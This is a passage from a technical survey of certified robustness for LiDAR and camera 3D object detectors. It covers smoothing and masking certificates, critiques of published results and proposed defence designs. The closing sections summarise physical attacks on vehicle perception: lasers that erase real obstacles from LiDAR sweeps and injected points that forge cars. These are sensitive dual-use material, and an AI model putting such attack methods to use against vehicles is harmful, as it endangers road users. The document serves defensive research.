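More noise lowers the percentile but scatters the points over more voxels. The next table assumes that points are evenly spread within their cells and that noise acts along all three axes.

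| Noise σ | Upper percentile, 200 points moved 1 cm | Points still in their 16 cm pillar | Points still in their 5 × 5 × 10 cm voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | above 99.9999 | 81% | 39% |
| 5 cm | 99.8 | 56% | 8% |
| 10 cm | 92 | 28% | 1.4% |
| 25 cm | 71 | 6% | 0.1% |

Noise of 2 cm leaves the scene fairly normal, but the certificate would take about six trillion detector runs. Increasing the noise to 10 cm reduces that to a couple of thousand, but moves almost every point into a different voxel. Smoothing avoids the proof problem that uncertain voxels cause, but the detector still has to recognize a car whose surface is blurred over several voxels.

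Training on noisy sweeps can help, and so might a denoiser for point clouds. Larger voxels keep more of the noisy points in their original voxels but lose detail. If the attacker can change only the measured range, the noise can be restricted to the direction of each laser beam. The formula for r stays the same, and the points no longer scatter sideways.

### COMMIT and the turning car

Turning a car by 10 degrees moves many of its points by tens of centimetres, far too much for a direct certificate. But the rotation has only one unknown, its angle. *COMMIT*, a 2025 AAAI paper by Huang, Chu and colleagues, uses this to certify a LiDAR detector, a camera detector and detectors that combine both sensors.

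COMMIT considers one vehicle in front of the automated car. The vehicle can turn by up to 30 degrees either way, or stand anywhere between 10 and 15 m ahead. The method divides the turning range into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees and the distance range into 500 steps of 1 cm. At each step, it runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the scene. The percentile bound then only has to cover the gap between steps.

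Camera pixels and point coordinates have different scales, so each sensor gets its own noise level, σₓ for the image and σₚ for the points. Let Mₓ and Mₚ be the largest distances from any allowed scene to the nearest step, measured in the image and in the point cloud. The lower quantile becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − √(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²)),

and the smoothed score anywhere in the range is at least the smallest such quantile over all steps. Rescaling the point coordinates by σₓ/σₚ makes the noise equal in both sensors and reduces the claim to the bound from Chiang and colleagues. The printed proof reverses the sign of the shift, but the theorem is correct. Reflectance could have a third noise level in the same way.

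Small steps keep the percentiles close to the median. If a car has 200 points that are 1.5 m from its centre on average, turning it by 0.1 degrees moves each point by about 2.6 mm, so Mₚ is about 4 cm. With σₚ = 0.25 m and no change in the image, the limits are roughly the 44th and 56th percentiles. This example assumes that the points turn with the car, which is only approximately true in real scans.

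Huang and colleagues separately certify that the highest-scoring vehicle box has a score of at least 0.8 and that the predicted box has a 3D IoU of at least 0.5 with the real vehicle. They need no bins because they follow only one box. For scenes with several objects, they suggest the alignment method from Chiang and colleagues.

### A bound on 3D overlap

The percentiles give limits on a box's centre, length, width, height and heading. Huang and colleagues turn these into a lower limit on IoU by dividing the smallest possible shared volume by the largest possible combined volume.

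For the shared volume, they take the smallest allowed length and width and draw a single convex shape containing every footprint of that size that fits the limits on centre and heading. A footprint's area outside the real car cannot exceed the part of this shape that lies outside the car. Subtracting that part from the footprint's area gives a lower limit on the overlap, and multiplying by the smallest overlap in height gives a lower limit on the shared volume. For the combined volume, they repeat the calculation with the largest allowed box and subtract the resulting overlap from the sum of the two boxes' volumes.

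For the earlier 4 m car, the centre error is up to 0.2 m and the length is between 3.8 and 4.2 m. Across all allowed centres, the smallest box covers −2.1 to 2.1 m. This range extends 0.1 m past each end of the car, so the overlap is at least 3.8 − 0.2 = 3.6 m. The largest box also overlaps the car by at least 3.6 m, so the union is at most 4 + 4.2 − 3.6 = 4.6 m. The IoU is therefore at least 3.6 / 4.6 ≈ 0.78. The exact minimum is 0.90, because the smallest box cannot stick out at both ends at once.

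An uncertain heading lowers the guaranteed IoU far more. Suppose the box has the right centre and size, 4 × 1.6 m, but its heading can be off by up to 5 degrees either way. The method encloses each corner's possible positions in a rectangle, and the shape around all four rectangles measures 4.12 × 1.94 m. Subtracting its excess area leaves a guaranteed IoU of only 0.60, although the true minimum is 0.89. The bound based on the area that a turning box can lose gives 0.88 and could replace this step without new detector runs.

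### What COMMIT certified

Huang and colleagues trained five detectors on noisy data from CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested them on 62 scenarios for turning and 62 for distance. The scenarios differ in location, vehicle colour and whether buildings and pedestrians are present. All five detectors found every vehicle correctly when nothing changed. The table gives the share of scenarios certified with an overall confidence of 95%.

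| Detector | Input | Score, turn up to 20° | IoU, turn up to 20° | Score, 10 to 15 m | IoU, 10 to 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MonoCon | camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50% | 69% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | both | 100% | 0% | 85% | 0% |

SECOND's certified shares of zero for the score depend on the threshold. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2024) also report results for lower thresholds in the appendices to an earlier version of the paper. With a minimum score of 0.5, they certified SECOND in every scenario for turns of up to 25 degrees and in 63% of scenarios for turns of up to 30 degrees. The smoothed detector still found the vehicle, but with less confidence. For changes in distance, the certified share was zero with a minimum score of 0.5 and 100% with a minimum of 0.2.

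The certified IoU for SECOND fell from 100% at 20 degrees to zero at 25, although the attack at 25 degrees failed in 97% of the scenarios. For changes in distance, it was zero from the start, even with a required IoU of 0.3. Under turning, the certified share for every detector in the 2024 version dropped to zero once the required IoU reached about 0.6, so none would be certified at the 0.7 that KITTI requires for cars. The loose treatment of headings may partly explain this.

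The results only partly support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that current fusion models are more robust than those with a single sensor. CLOCs, which combines SECOND with a camera detector, did better than SECOND alone at large angles and for changes in distance, but SECOND had the better certified IoU for turns of up to 20 degrees. No single detector achieved the paper's main result for 30 degrees, which was a certified score in all scenarios and a certified IoU in 53%. The score came from FocalsConv and the IoU from CLOCs.

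Some of the figures also contradict each other. A further test in the 2024 version covers 15 of the 62 turning scenarios and gives SECOND a certified IoU of 0% for turns of up to 10 degrees, whereas the main results give 100% for all 62. They cannot both be right, so SECOND's best result is uncertain. The 2025 paper lists a certified score for MVX-Net in 99.71% of scenarios at 30 degrees, although an attack left only 93.55% intact. The certified share is a guaranteed minimum, so it cannot be higher than the share left intact by an attack. Nor is 99.71% a possible share of 62 scenarios.

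The printed pseudocode also contains a statistical mistake. It divides a number by the number of steps and uses the result as a confidence level, but only the allowed error should be divided this way. Followed literally, the pseudocode would select percentiles on the unsafe side. The fix is simple, and the stated 95% confidence depends on whether the experiments' code includes it.

### What happens between two steps

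COMMIT runs the detector only at the steps, so the certificate depends on knowing how much the input can change between them. Huang and colleagues assume that, within a small enough interval, no two scenes differ by more than the scenes at its ends. They say this assumption is hard to prove, and they test it by plotting distances between randomly chosen pairs of scenes.

The plots support the assumption for camera images, but they include no point clouds. For turning, the test used intervals 0.06 degrees wide, while the certificates use intervals of 0.1 degrees. The scenes came from six locations, all with buildings and no pedestrians.

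Point clouds are the harder case because a laser beam can jump from one surface to another. For example, a beam might pass close to the edge of a car 10 m from the scanner, with a wall behind it 30 m from the scanner. If the car looks narrowest from the scanner when turned by 0.05 degrees, the beam could hit the car at 0 and 0.1 degrees but hit the wall at 0.05 degrees. The points recorded at 0 and 0.1 degrees would be millimetres apart, but the point recorded at 0.05 degrees would be 20 m from both, which is 80 times the noise level if σₚ is 0.25 m. This is rare, but a certificate for every angle has to exclude it.

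The theorem also assumes that the number of points stays the same, but a turning car can gain or lose echoes. A simulator could avoid both problems by computing the exact angles at which each beam changes surface and splitting the range of angles there. The jumps would remain, so the detector would need a separate set of noisy runs on each side of every jump.

### Noise on the angle instead of the points

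Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, in *3DeformRS*, put the noise on the deformation itself. To certify a classifier against rotation, they turn an object by many random angles and average the predictions. Let p_A be the average probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. If the random angles are uniform between −λ and λ, the prediction cannot change for any rotation up to

λ·(p_A − p_B).

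For Gaussian noise, the limit is σ/2·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). With λ = 20 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guarantee covers 16 degrees. Neither formula depends on the number of points.

On single objects, for rotations of up to 3 degrees and 1,024 points, Pérez and colleagues certified 100% of the objects that PointNet classified correctly, compared with 37.1% for 3DCertify. Without a graphics card, 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds to certify a 64-point PointNet for 1 degree and 89,000 for 10 degrees. Pérez and colleagues' method took about 40 seconds per noise level, whatever the angle.

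The comparison is not quite equal, because 3DCertify gives a deterministic proof for the original network, while 3DeformRS gives a probabilistic one for the smoothed network. Pérez and colleagues also tried up to 18 noise levels and kept the best result for each object, but a deployed classifier would normally use one fixed level.

Pérez and colleagues also tested independent noise on every point, which is much closer to sensor error. The average certified radius was between 0.05 and 0.10 for four networks and two collections of objects. The objects are scaled to a standard size, and if all 1,024 points of an object move the same distance, even a radius of 0.10 allows each point to move only 0.003. They acknowledge that this kind of certificate covers only imperceptible changes.

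For a LiDAR detector, adding noise to the angle suits errors that affect the whole sweep, such as a scanner mounted slightly askew. An error of 1 degree moves a point 35 m away by 61 cm, and the combined size r of the shifts over 100,000 points is far too large for coordinate noise to give useful bounds. With Gaussian noise on the angle with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the bounds on a car's smoothed score under the same error are just the 16th and 84th percentiles of its score under the noise.

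To turn only one car within a sweep, the deployed detector would first have to identify the car's points, and it could not create echoes from surfaces the scanner had not seen. COMMIT avoids this problem because its deployed detector only adds noise to the coordinates. COMMIT needs the turned scenes only for the certificate, and a simulator can supply them.

### Paying for the smoothed detector

A smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed detector, so the original may still miss a car after a change that leaves the median intact. The usual solution is to deploy the smoothed detector, which requires many runs for every sweep. Huang and colleagues argue that the slow certification happens before deployment and that smoothed inference is efficient afterwards. At the 71 milliseconds that Yin and colleagues measured for the first stage of CenterPoint, the 600,000 runs for one turning scenario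 would take about 12 hours, which is acceptable for an offline test. But 1,000 runs per sweep would take 71 seconds, and the scanner delivers ten sweeps per second.

The certificate needs fewer runs if it allows for a less precise median. The following estimate is not from a published detector. The median of 101 runs falls outside the range between the true 25th and 75th percentiles in fewer than one case in a million. For 200 points that each move by 1 cm, with σ = 0.1 m, allowing for this imprecision raises the upper percentile from 92 to 98. The 101 runs would still take 7 seconds per sweep, so keeping up with the scanner would require about 72 graphics processors.

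Smoothing also makes the detector less accurate or less confident, even without an attack. Training with noise reduces this effect but does not remove it. In the turning test, Huang and colleagues could certify SECOND in 100% of scenarios with noise of 0.25, but in only 34% with noise of 0.5, for angles up to 10 degrees and a minimum score of 0.5. More noise helped mainly with large angles and with more stable detectors such as CLOCs.

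Gaussian noise offers almost no protection against added or removed points. The distance r is defined only between clouds with the same number of points. One could treat a removed point as one that has moved out of the detection range, but moving a single point by 5 m gives r = 50σ when σ is 0.1 m. Certificates for added and removed points need a different kind of randomness, such as running the detector on random subsets of the points.

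## Masking and splitting the point cloud

Random subsets help against added and removed points because a point left out of a subset cannot affect the detector's output. A defence can run the detector on many copies of a sweep, each with different points missing. If the attacker controls only part of the input, some copies may contain none of the attacker's changes. On those copies, the detector returns the same output as it would without the attack.

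The defence can't identify the clean copies, but a certificate requires only a lower limit on their number. If at least one of the copies that still show a car must be clean, the defence can keep the boxes from every copy, which will include the clean copy's box. If the attacker can reach at most five of 20 copies, the defence can also count each copy's detection as a vote. A car detected in 14 copies before the attack then keeps at least nine votes, while a fake car that appears in no clean copy gets at most five.

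Researchers have done this for camera detectors and for classifiers of single point clouds. The camera work covers attacks on patches, which are small regions, such as a printed sticker, where the attacker can set every pixel to any value.

### A second network that raises an alert

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gave the first certificate against patches that make a camera detector miss an object. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that locates objects without classifying them. If the second network finds an object where the detector has no box, the defence raises an alert.

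A patch can affect only a few of the second network's features, because each feature depends on 33 × 33 pixels. A 416 × 416 image gives 48 × 48 features, spaced eight pixels apart, so a 32 × 32 patch affects at most (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 features in each direction. Each feature provides evidence for each class, and the network sets negative evidence to zero. It then adds the evidence over overlapping windows and marks the places where the total for some object class passes a threshold.

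Since evidence is never negative, an attacker's best way to hide an object is to set the touched features to zero. The certification procedure zeroes these features for every possible patch position and checks whether a large enough cluster of marks remains inside the object's true box. If it always does, any such attack leaves either a predicted box that overlaps the object or an alert from the defence. The predicted box may have the wrong class or size. A single box over the whole image would also satisfy the guarantee, because the defence would count every mark as explained.

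Xiang and Mittal found that their defence lowered YOLOv4's average precision on KITTI's camera images from 93.1% to 92.4%. They certified 30.6% of objects against a patch far from the object, 10.9% against one close to it and 2.1% against one on top of it. The defence also raised a false alert on 1.7% of unaltered images, which at ten images per second would be one every six seconds on average.

### Hiding half the image at a time

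*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) dropped the second network and the alerts. The defence draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs an unmodified detector twice, blacking out a different side each time. This makes 120 runs, plus one on the full image. Some lines miss the patch wherever it is, and blacking out the patch's side of such a line removes the patch completely. The defence requires no information about the patch's shape, size or position.

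Keeping every box would produce many duplicates, so the defence prunes them in two steps:

1. Delete a box from a masked copy if a single box of the same class from the full image covers more than a share τ of it. The default for τ is 0.6.
2. Group the remaining masked boxes that overlap heavily, and replace each group with one box that covers them all.

An attacker may control the boxes from the full image and from every copy in which the patch is visible, so the certificate has to hold whatever those boxes are. Let g be the true box and b a box that the detector finds on a copy with the patch hidden. The final output then contains a box that covers more than a share T of the object if

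(τ·|b| − |b outside g|) / |g| > T,

where |·| stands for area. Suppose the object has an area of 100, and b has an area of 65, of which 60 lies on the object. Only a box that covers more than 0.6 × 65 = 39 units of b can delete it. At most five of those units lie outside the object, so the box that replaces b covers more than 34% of the object. If no box deletes b, the second step can only enlarge it. The procedure repeats this check for every patch position and certifies the object if each position has at least one suitable mask.

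The table gives Xiang and colleagues' results on KITTI's camera images for a square patch that covers 1% of the image. Both defences use the same base detector, which had an average precision of 93.2% without a defence. Certified recall is the share of real objects with a certificate, measured at a confidence threshold where the detector finds 80% of objects in unaltered images.

| Defence | Average precision | Patch far away | Patch close | Patch on the object |
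|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

ObjectSeeker also guarantees the right class, which DetectorGuard cannot do. But both rows use T = 0, so any box that overlaps the object counts as a detection. Certified recall can exceed 80% because this criterion is looser than the ordinary one, which requires an IoU of at least 0.5. On the Pascal VOC photographs, certified recall for distant patches was 58.9% at T = 0 but only 34.5% when averaged over all values of T.

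Requiring a box to cover the object doesn't limit the box's size, and an attacker can enlarge a merged group by adding boxes. Cheng's non-max-inclusion has the same weakness. A variant of ObjectSeeker therefore guarantees an IoU for objects far from the patch. It sets aside boxes near the edge of a mask and deletes any other box only if that box has an IoU above 0.8 with one it keeps. For an IoU of at least 0.5, the variant certified 48.3% of the objects in Pascal VOC. There are no KITTI figures for it.

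Defending against a second patch takes much more computation, because each copy must hide two regions. Xiang and colleagues tried all pairs of 40 masks on 200 photographs and obtained a certified recall of 51.7% for two small, distant patches. They checked only one in 2,500 of the possible position pairs, so this figure is an estimate.

### Voting on parts of a point cloud

The methods for point clouds limit the number of changed points, wherever they are. Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, classify an object by drawing many random subsets of k points and taking the most common label. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k points from n. If an attacker modifies r of the n points, a random subset avoids all of them with probability

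q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

Let p_A be the winning label's share of the votes over all subsets, and p_B the runner-up's. The attacker can take at most 1 − q from the winner and give at most 1 − q to the runner-up, so the label cannot change if 1 − q < (p_A − p_B)/2. For removed points the condition relaxes to 1 − q < p_A − p_B, and for added points it is C(n + r, k)/C(n, k) − 1 < p_A − p_B.

With n = 2,048, k = 16, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the label stays the same for up to 69 modified, 79 added or 228 removed points. In practice, p_A and p_B are estimates from 10,000 random subsets, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. On ModelNet40, Liu, Jia and Gong certified 69.7% of objects against 30 modified points, while an attack of that size reduced an undefended PointNet to 0% accuracy.

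Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, removed the randomness. They convert each point's coordinates to text, apply a hash function (which turns the text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text), and use the result to put the point in one of m groups. A classifier votes on each group that isn't empty. An added or removed point affects one group. A modified point can affect two, the one it leaves and the one it enters. If M_A groups vote for the winner and M_B for the runner-up, the label survives

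t = ⌊(M_A − M_B) / (2τ)⌋

changed points, where τ is now the number of groups that one change can affect, either 1 or 2. The factor of 2 in the denominator is there because each affected group can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. If the rule for ties favours the runner-up, M_B increases by one. With 400 groups, 310 votes for "car" and 49 for "van", the label is certain to survive 130 added or removed points, or 65 modified ones.

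PointCert certified 79% of objects with 10,000 points against 50 arbitrarily modified points, and PointGuard certified none. To match the two methods' accuracy on unaltered objects, Zhang, Jia and colleagues used subsets of 256 points for PointGuard. With 27 modified points, more than half of all subsets of that size contain at least one, so PointGuard could not have certified any object against 50 even with a perfect classifier.

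Small groups are also a weakness. PointCert's groups held about 25 points each, and when an attack removed thousands of points, PointGuard did better because its subsets always stay the same size. To perform well, both methods need a classifier trained on such small samples. Alternatively, a network can fill in each group's missing points before classification, although PointCert's certified accuracy was lower with this approach.

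Neither method covers a small shift in every point. With PointCert, even a change in the last digit of a coordinate can move the point to another group. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) aims to cover such shifts with a method called FreqCert. FreqCert connects each point to its neighbours in a graph, computes the graph's frequencies (patterns that vary slowly or quickly across the object), and groups points by the frequency at which they respond most strongly. A classifier then labels 32 overlapping groups of 128 points, and a vote over the labels gives the prediction. The paper reports certificates on ModelNet40 for total shifts of up to about 0.12, while Gaussian smoothing certified nothing beyond 0.02.

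However, FreqCert's theorem as stated counts only points that change group, while the classifier also receives the new coordinates of points that stay in their group. The certified radius doesn't depend on the classifier, so it would be the same even for one whose vote changes whenever the last digit of a coordinate changes. The theorem also allows up to 15 of the 32 groups to change their votes, which is safe only if nearly all of them agreed beforehand. Without a further condition on how the classifier responds to shifted points, these figures are not valid certificates.

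### Three designs for a LiDAR sweep

No published defence of this kind appears to provide a certificate for a LiDAR detector. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) describes countermeasures for LiDAR scenes, including CARLO, which uses the physics of occlusion to identify fake points, and a network that adds information from a front view of the scene to the detector's input. Both can stop particular attacks, but neither comes with a proof.

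The designs below follow from the masking principle and the geometry of a sweep, not from a published LiDAR detector.

The closest counterpart to ObjectSeeker is a defence that runs the detector on 36 half-circles around the vehicle, starting at 0, 10, 20 degrees and so on. The attacker can add, remove or move any number of points, but only within one sector of unknown width and direction. If a car is at least 10 degrees away from that sector on both sides, and neither the sector nor the car is wider than 170 degrees, some half-circle contains the whole car and none of the changes.

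**Ground tiles.** The defence divides a 70 × 80 m area into 56 cores of 10 × 10 m and runs the detector separately on the points in each core and a 5 m margin around it. It keeps only boxes centred in the core or just outside it. This small overlap prevents two neighbouring tiles from both rejecting the same car. Changes more than about 15 m from a car's centre along either axis then cannot affect its box, however many places the attacker changes at once.

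**Interleaved groups.** This defence adapts PointCert. It splits the sweep into 20 groups, runs the detector on each, and reports a car if enough groups find one in the same place. PointCert assigns points to groups by hashing their coordinates because a point cloud has no fixed order, but a scanner records the direction of each pulse. If that direction determines the group, a point whose range changes stays in the same group and affects only that group instead of two.

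To protect against both lost and fake cars when t points change, the detector must require more than t votes, and a real car must still have enough votes after losing t. This takes at least 2t + 1 groups. Each parameter of the reported box can be the median over the groups that voted. If 17 groups vote, the median is the ninth value in sorted order, and an attacker who reaches five groups can only move it between the original fourth and fourteenth values. This is like median smoothing, but without noise or a chance of error.

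| Design | A car is safe from | What ends the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 36 half-circles | any changes in one sector at least 10° away | changes in opposite directions |
| 56 ground tiles | any changes more than about 15 m away | changes near the car |
| 20 groups | at most nine changed points anywhere | ten or more changed points |

The figure of nine in the last row assumes that all 20 groups find the car and that ten votes are required.

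None of these designs needs a relaxation of voxelization, because the proof does not involve a range of inputs. A clean copy contains the same points with and without the attack, so the same voxels are occupied, sparse convolution uses the same rulebook and NMS compares the same scores. Checking a sweep takes one detector run per copy, and the detector can be any size.

As with any deterministic certificate, the rule for dropping excess points must be fixed. Any step that uses the whole sweep, such as estimating the height of the road, must come after the split. Otherwise a change in one copy could affect all of them.

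Overlapping copies also need a safe way to merge boxes. The IoU variant of ObjectSeeker would work, since its proof uses only areas and therefore also holds for rotated boxes and for volumes. Let A be the part of the true box that the clean copy's box misses, B the part they share, and C the part of the clean copy's box outside the true one. If only a kept box with an IoU above 0.8 can delete the clean box, the final IoU exceeds

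(0.8·B − 0.2·C) / (A + B + C).

For a 4 m car whose box on the clean copy is the right size but 0.2 m too far forward, this gives (0.8 × 3.8 − 0.2 × 0.2)/4.2 = 0.71, just above KITTI's threshold. A box 0.3 m too far forward gives 0.67, which is below the threshold.

### Lost cars, starved groups and false alarms

Masking cannot help detect a car that lies behind the mask. A car seen from behind at 20 m covers less than 5 degrees, so an attacker who controls a 10-degree sector can cover all of it, and every masked copy that removes the attack also removes the car. ObjectSeeker has the same problem when a patch is on the object. The half-circles also give no guarantee within 10 degrees of the attack, or 3.5 m at a distance of 20 m. Starting a half-circle every 5 degrees would halve this gap but require 72 runs.

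A cut can also leave only part of a car visible. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports the corruption error, a measure of lost average precision, for LiDAR detectors that look for cars in KITTI. It averaged 15.5% when pieces of the objects were missing. Those gaps were random, whereas an attacker would choose the most harmful one.

Ground tiles work well for points that an attacker inserts into the recorded data. A real object in the road also blocks the laser and removes echoes behind it, possibly in tiles far away. Sectors fit this case better, since the object and its shadow lie in the same directions from the sensor.

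Splitting the point cloud into groups leaves too few points per object. A car with 100 points would have about five in each of 20 groups. A 64-beam scan divided 20 ways has about as many points per group as a three-beam scan, although they are spread more evenly. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that detectors were already fragile to point removal on nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with 32 beams, because the sweeps lost essential geometric landmarks. PointCert's 400 groups would not work, because a sweep of 100,000 points would have only 250 points per group, and at most 100 groups could contain any part of the 100-point car.

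Five groups are more realistic. Each would have about 20 of the car's points, and two changed points would not alter the result of the vote. Splitting each ground tile into five groups would combine the two guarantees. A car found by all five groups would then still be detected despite two changed points nearby and any number further away. An experiment is needed to test whether a detector can find most cars with a fifth of the points. The detector would probably have to be trained on such thinned sweeps, as the classifiers were.

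Keeping every box protects recall but causes false alarms, and Xiang and colleagues found that precision was very low when they did this. In a LiDAR sweep, the edge of a half-circle can cut a car in two, and the detector may then predict a full-sized box in the wrong place. If each of the 36 runs adds one unmatched box in every ten sweeps, the merged result has up to 3.6 extra boxes per sweep on average. Discarding boxes near an edge removes many of these, and the car is usually still detected because another half-circle shows all of it.

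An attacker can also create false boxes on purpose. Half-circles don't prevent this, because a convincing fake car appears in as many copies as a real one in the same direction. Tiles limit the fake to the area around the changed points. Only voting among groups can rule it out, and only if the attacker reaches fewer groups than the required number of votes. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* reports that pillar-based detectors are especially susceptible to added points, so a defence that keeps every box would be a poor choice for them.

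Running time depends more on the total area processed than on the number of runs. At 71 milliseconds per run, as for CenterPoint's first stage, 36 full runs would take 2.6 seconds per sweep, though half-circles need only part of that work. Twenty groups would take about 1.4 seconds, because the dense layers process the whole map regardless of the number of points. The 56 tiles together cover four times the area of a single full run, so they would take roughly 0.3 seconds. The copies are independent and easy to run in parallel. To finish within the 0.1 seconds between sweeps, the tiles would need about three graphics processors and the groups about 15. ObjectSeeker needed 40 milliseconds per image with eight processors, but it used smaller images and only 40 masks.

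All three designs lose their certificates if the changes are spread widely enough. Two changed points on opposite sides of the vehicle leave no half-circle clean, and 16 well-placed points can reach every ground tile. One changed point will rarely hide a car, but the certificates no longer apply because they don't rely on any assumption about how the detector reacts to a copy that contains changed points.

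Ordinary range noise moves nearly every point, so no design leaves a clean copy. To cover noise as well, the defence would have to certify each copy against small movements of all its points, and the verifier would again have to handle points that can fall into more than one voxel.

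## Which attacks each kind of guarantee covers

Smoothing gives almost no protection against added points, and masking gives none against noise in every point. The right approach therefore depends on which changes a detector is likely to face. It also depends on whether a proof about a mathematical model holds for the program that runs in the vehicle.

Attack experiments help with the first question because a sound verifier cannot certify a car that some allowed change already hides.

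### Moved, added and removed points

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a July 2026 study by Chandorkar and colleagues, compares two older detectors with two recent ones. The recent ones are PillarNeSt, which uses pillars and a backbone pretrained on images, and FocalFormer3D, which uses voxels and a transformer. The main attacks had full access to each detector and were designed to lower its confidence and the IoU of its boxes. The table shows the share of its average precision for cars that each detector lost on nuScenes.

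| Detector | Grid cells | Points moved | Points added | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | pillars | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% |
| PillarNeSt | pillars | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| CenterPoint | voxels | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| FocalFormer3D | voxels | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% |

Adding points was the most damaging attack on the pillar detectors, while moving points was the most damaging on the voxel detectors. Moving points reduced CenterPoint's precision on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists by 85.8%.

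Zhang and colleagues (2022) found the opposite for moved points. PointPillars was far weaker than SECOND, largely because of its offset features. The two studies used different attacks and datasets, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to the worst case.

When the detectors still found an object, the attacks often disturbed its predicted heading. A certificate for the score alone would not cover such errors.

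Chandorkar and colleagues also tried a black-box attack, which has no access to the detectors' internals. It typically reduced precision by less than 2.6%, and they conclude that the models are robust to black-box attacks. That conclusion is too broad, because it rests on one attack that makes small, concealed changes. Laser attacks also need no access to the detector's internals, and they do far more damage.

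### Changes that follow a simple rule

A detector may fail because it is fragile or because the attack is exceptionally strong. To separate these explanations, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari used no optimization in *Hi-ALPS*. They changed 25% or 50% of the points on each detected object according to fixed rules, and tested six detectors on KITTI, including PointPillars and SECOND. The rules form five levels:

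1. Random points move a short distance in random directions.
2. Random points move toward the object's centre.
3. The outermost points move toward the centre.
4. Points appear or disappear at random places on the object.
5. Points appear or disappear at its outer edges.

Level 1 had no significant effect on any detector. With half of the points changed, level 2 reduced mean average precision to about 75% of its original value, and level 5 reduced it to less than half.

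The level 1 result helps with the dispute over certificates based on random sampling. Points could move by at most 1% of the box's diagonal, or about 4.5 cm for a car. Random shifts of this size barely affected PointPillars, but the optimized attack in the 2022 study cut its accuracy by two thirds at 5 cm. The optimized attack could also move more points, but the large difference suggests that random tests can miss serious failures.

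At levels 2 and 3, a point can move all the way to the object's centre. If 100 points each move 1 m, the combined L2 distance is 10 m, or 100 times a noise level of 0.1 m. Smoothing cannot cover this, and if a verifier lets each point move that far, its bounds will allow almost every pillar on the car to be empty.

There is also no simple rule for which points matter most. Chandorkar and colleagues found that removing points from the inner part of the box did more damage, whereas Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari assume that the outer points matter most because they define an object's outline.

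### Lasers that erase real obstacles

An attacker can also shine a laser into the scanner itself to keep real echoes out of the point cloud. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao and colleagues (2022) removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a 92.7% success rate in tests with a vehicle moving at no more than 5 km/h.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a vehicle driving at 60 km/h from up to 110 m away. Their removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 m away, its braking distance. On three commercial scanners, a newer version of the attack removed over 96% of the points in a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. At 20 m, that window measures about 7 × 5.6 m, enough to cover a car. In a separate test, a vehicle controlled by the driving software Autoware failed to detect an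 object the size of an SUV and crashed into a mock car.

In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) used Waymo data to simulate laser attacks that remove LiDAR points, and tested nine modern detectors. When the laser removed every point in a 20-degree sector, the detectors missed 94% to 100% of the targeted vehicles. In a 60-degree sector, the laser removed only 90% of the points, and the detectors missed 50% to 77% of the targeted vehicles.

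The second result also matters for splitting a sweep into groups. With ten groups, each would contain about a tenth of a car's points. At roughly that density, the four detectors that used a single LiDAR sweep and no camera found only 23% to 29% of the targets. They had not trained on such sparse data, so retraining might help, but ten groups look like too many for an ordinary detector.

If an attacker's laser removes every point in a sector, no certificate can guarantee that the detector will find a car there. The sweep would look the same whether the sector contained a car, a lorry or an empty road, so the detector would give the same output in all three cases. A monitor could still raise an alert about the missing points, because even an empty road normally returns echoes from the ground.

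For cars outside the sector, if the sector has a fixed width and loses every point, a verifier can run the detector once for each direction the sector could face. At the angular resolution used in the simulation, a full turn has about 2,651 directions. At 71 milliseconds per run, checking them all takes about three minutes and gives an exact answer for the original detector. This is an estimate, not a published certificate. If a few points survive at random, there are too many combinations to check, but a certificate for random changes would suit that case.

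A second scanner may also help. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) assumes that laser equipment can compromise only one LiDAR at a time. Under that assumption, running the detector separately on each scanner's points gives at least one run on unspoofed points. The same paper notes that a specially shaped object on the road can deceive several scanners at once.

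### Forged vehicles

Attackers can also add points that imitate a car. *Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) studies forged cars 5 to 10 m ahead, where they could make a vehicle brake suddenly. The attacker may add up to 200 points anywhere. A real car this close normally has more, and the defence uses this difference.

The defence divides each detected car into pillars 1 m wide. A small network classifies each pillar by whether its points look like part of a real object at that distance from the scanner. If too few pillars pass, the defence deletes the detection. In most tests it removed at least 70% of the forged cars, compared with less than 30% for the best earlier method.

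However, the defence provides no certificate. When the attack also targeted the small network, the defence reduced the attack's success rate against PointPillars from about 45% to between 13% and 22%. In simulated drives with the driving software Apollo, harsh braking fell from two runs in 15 to none. With so few runs, the true rate of harsh braking could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

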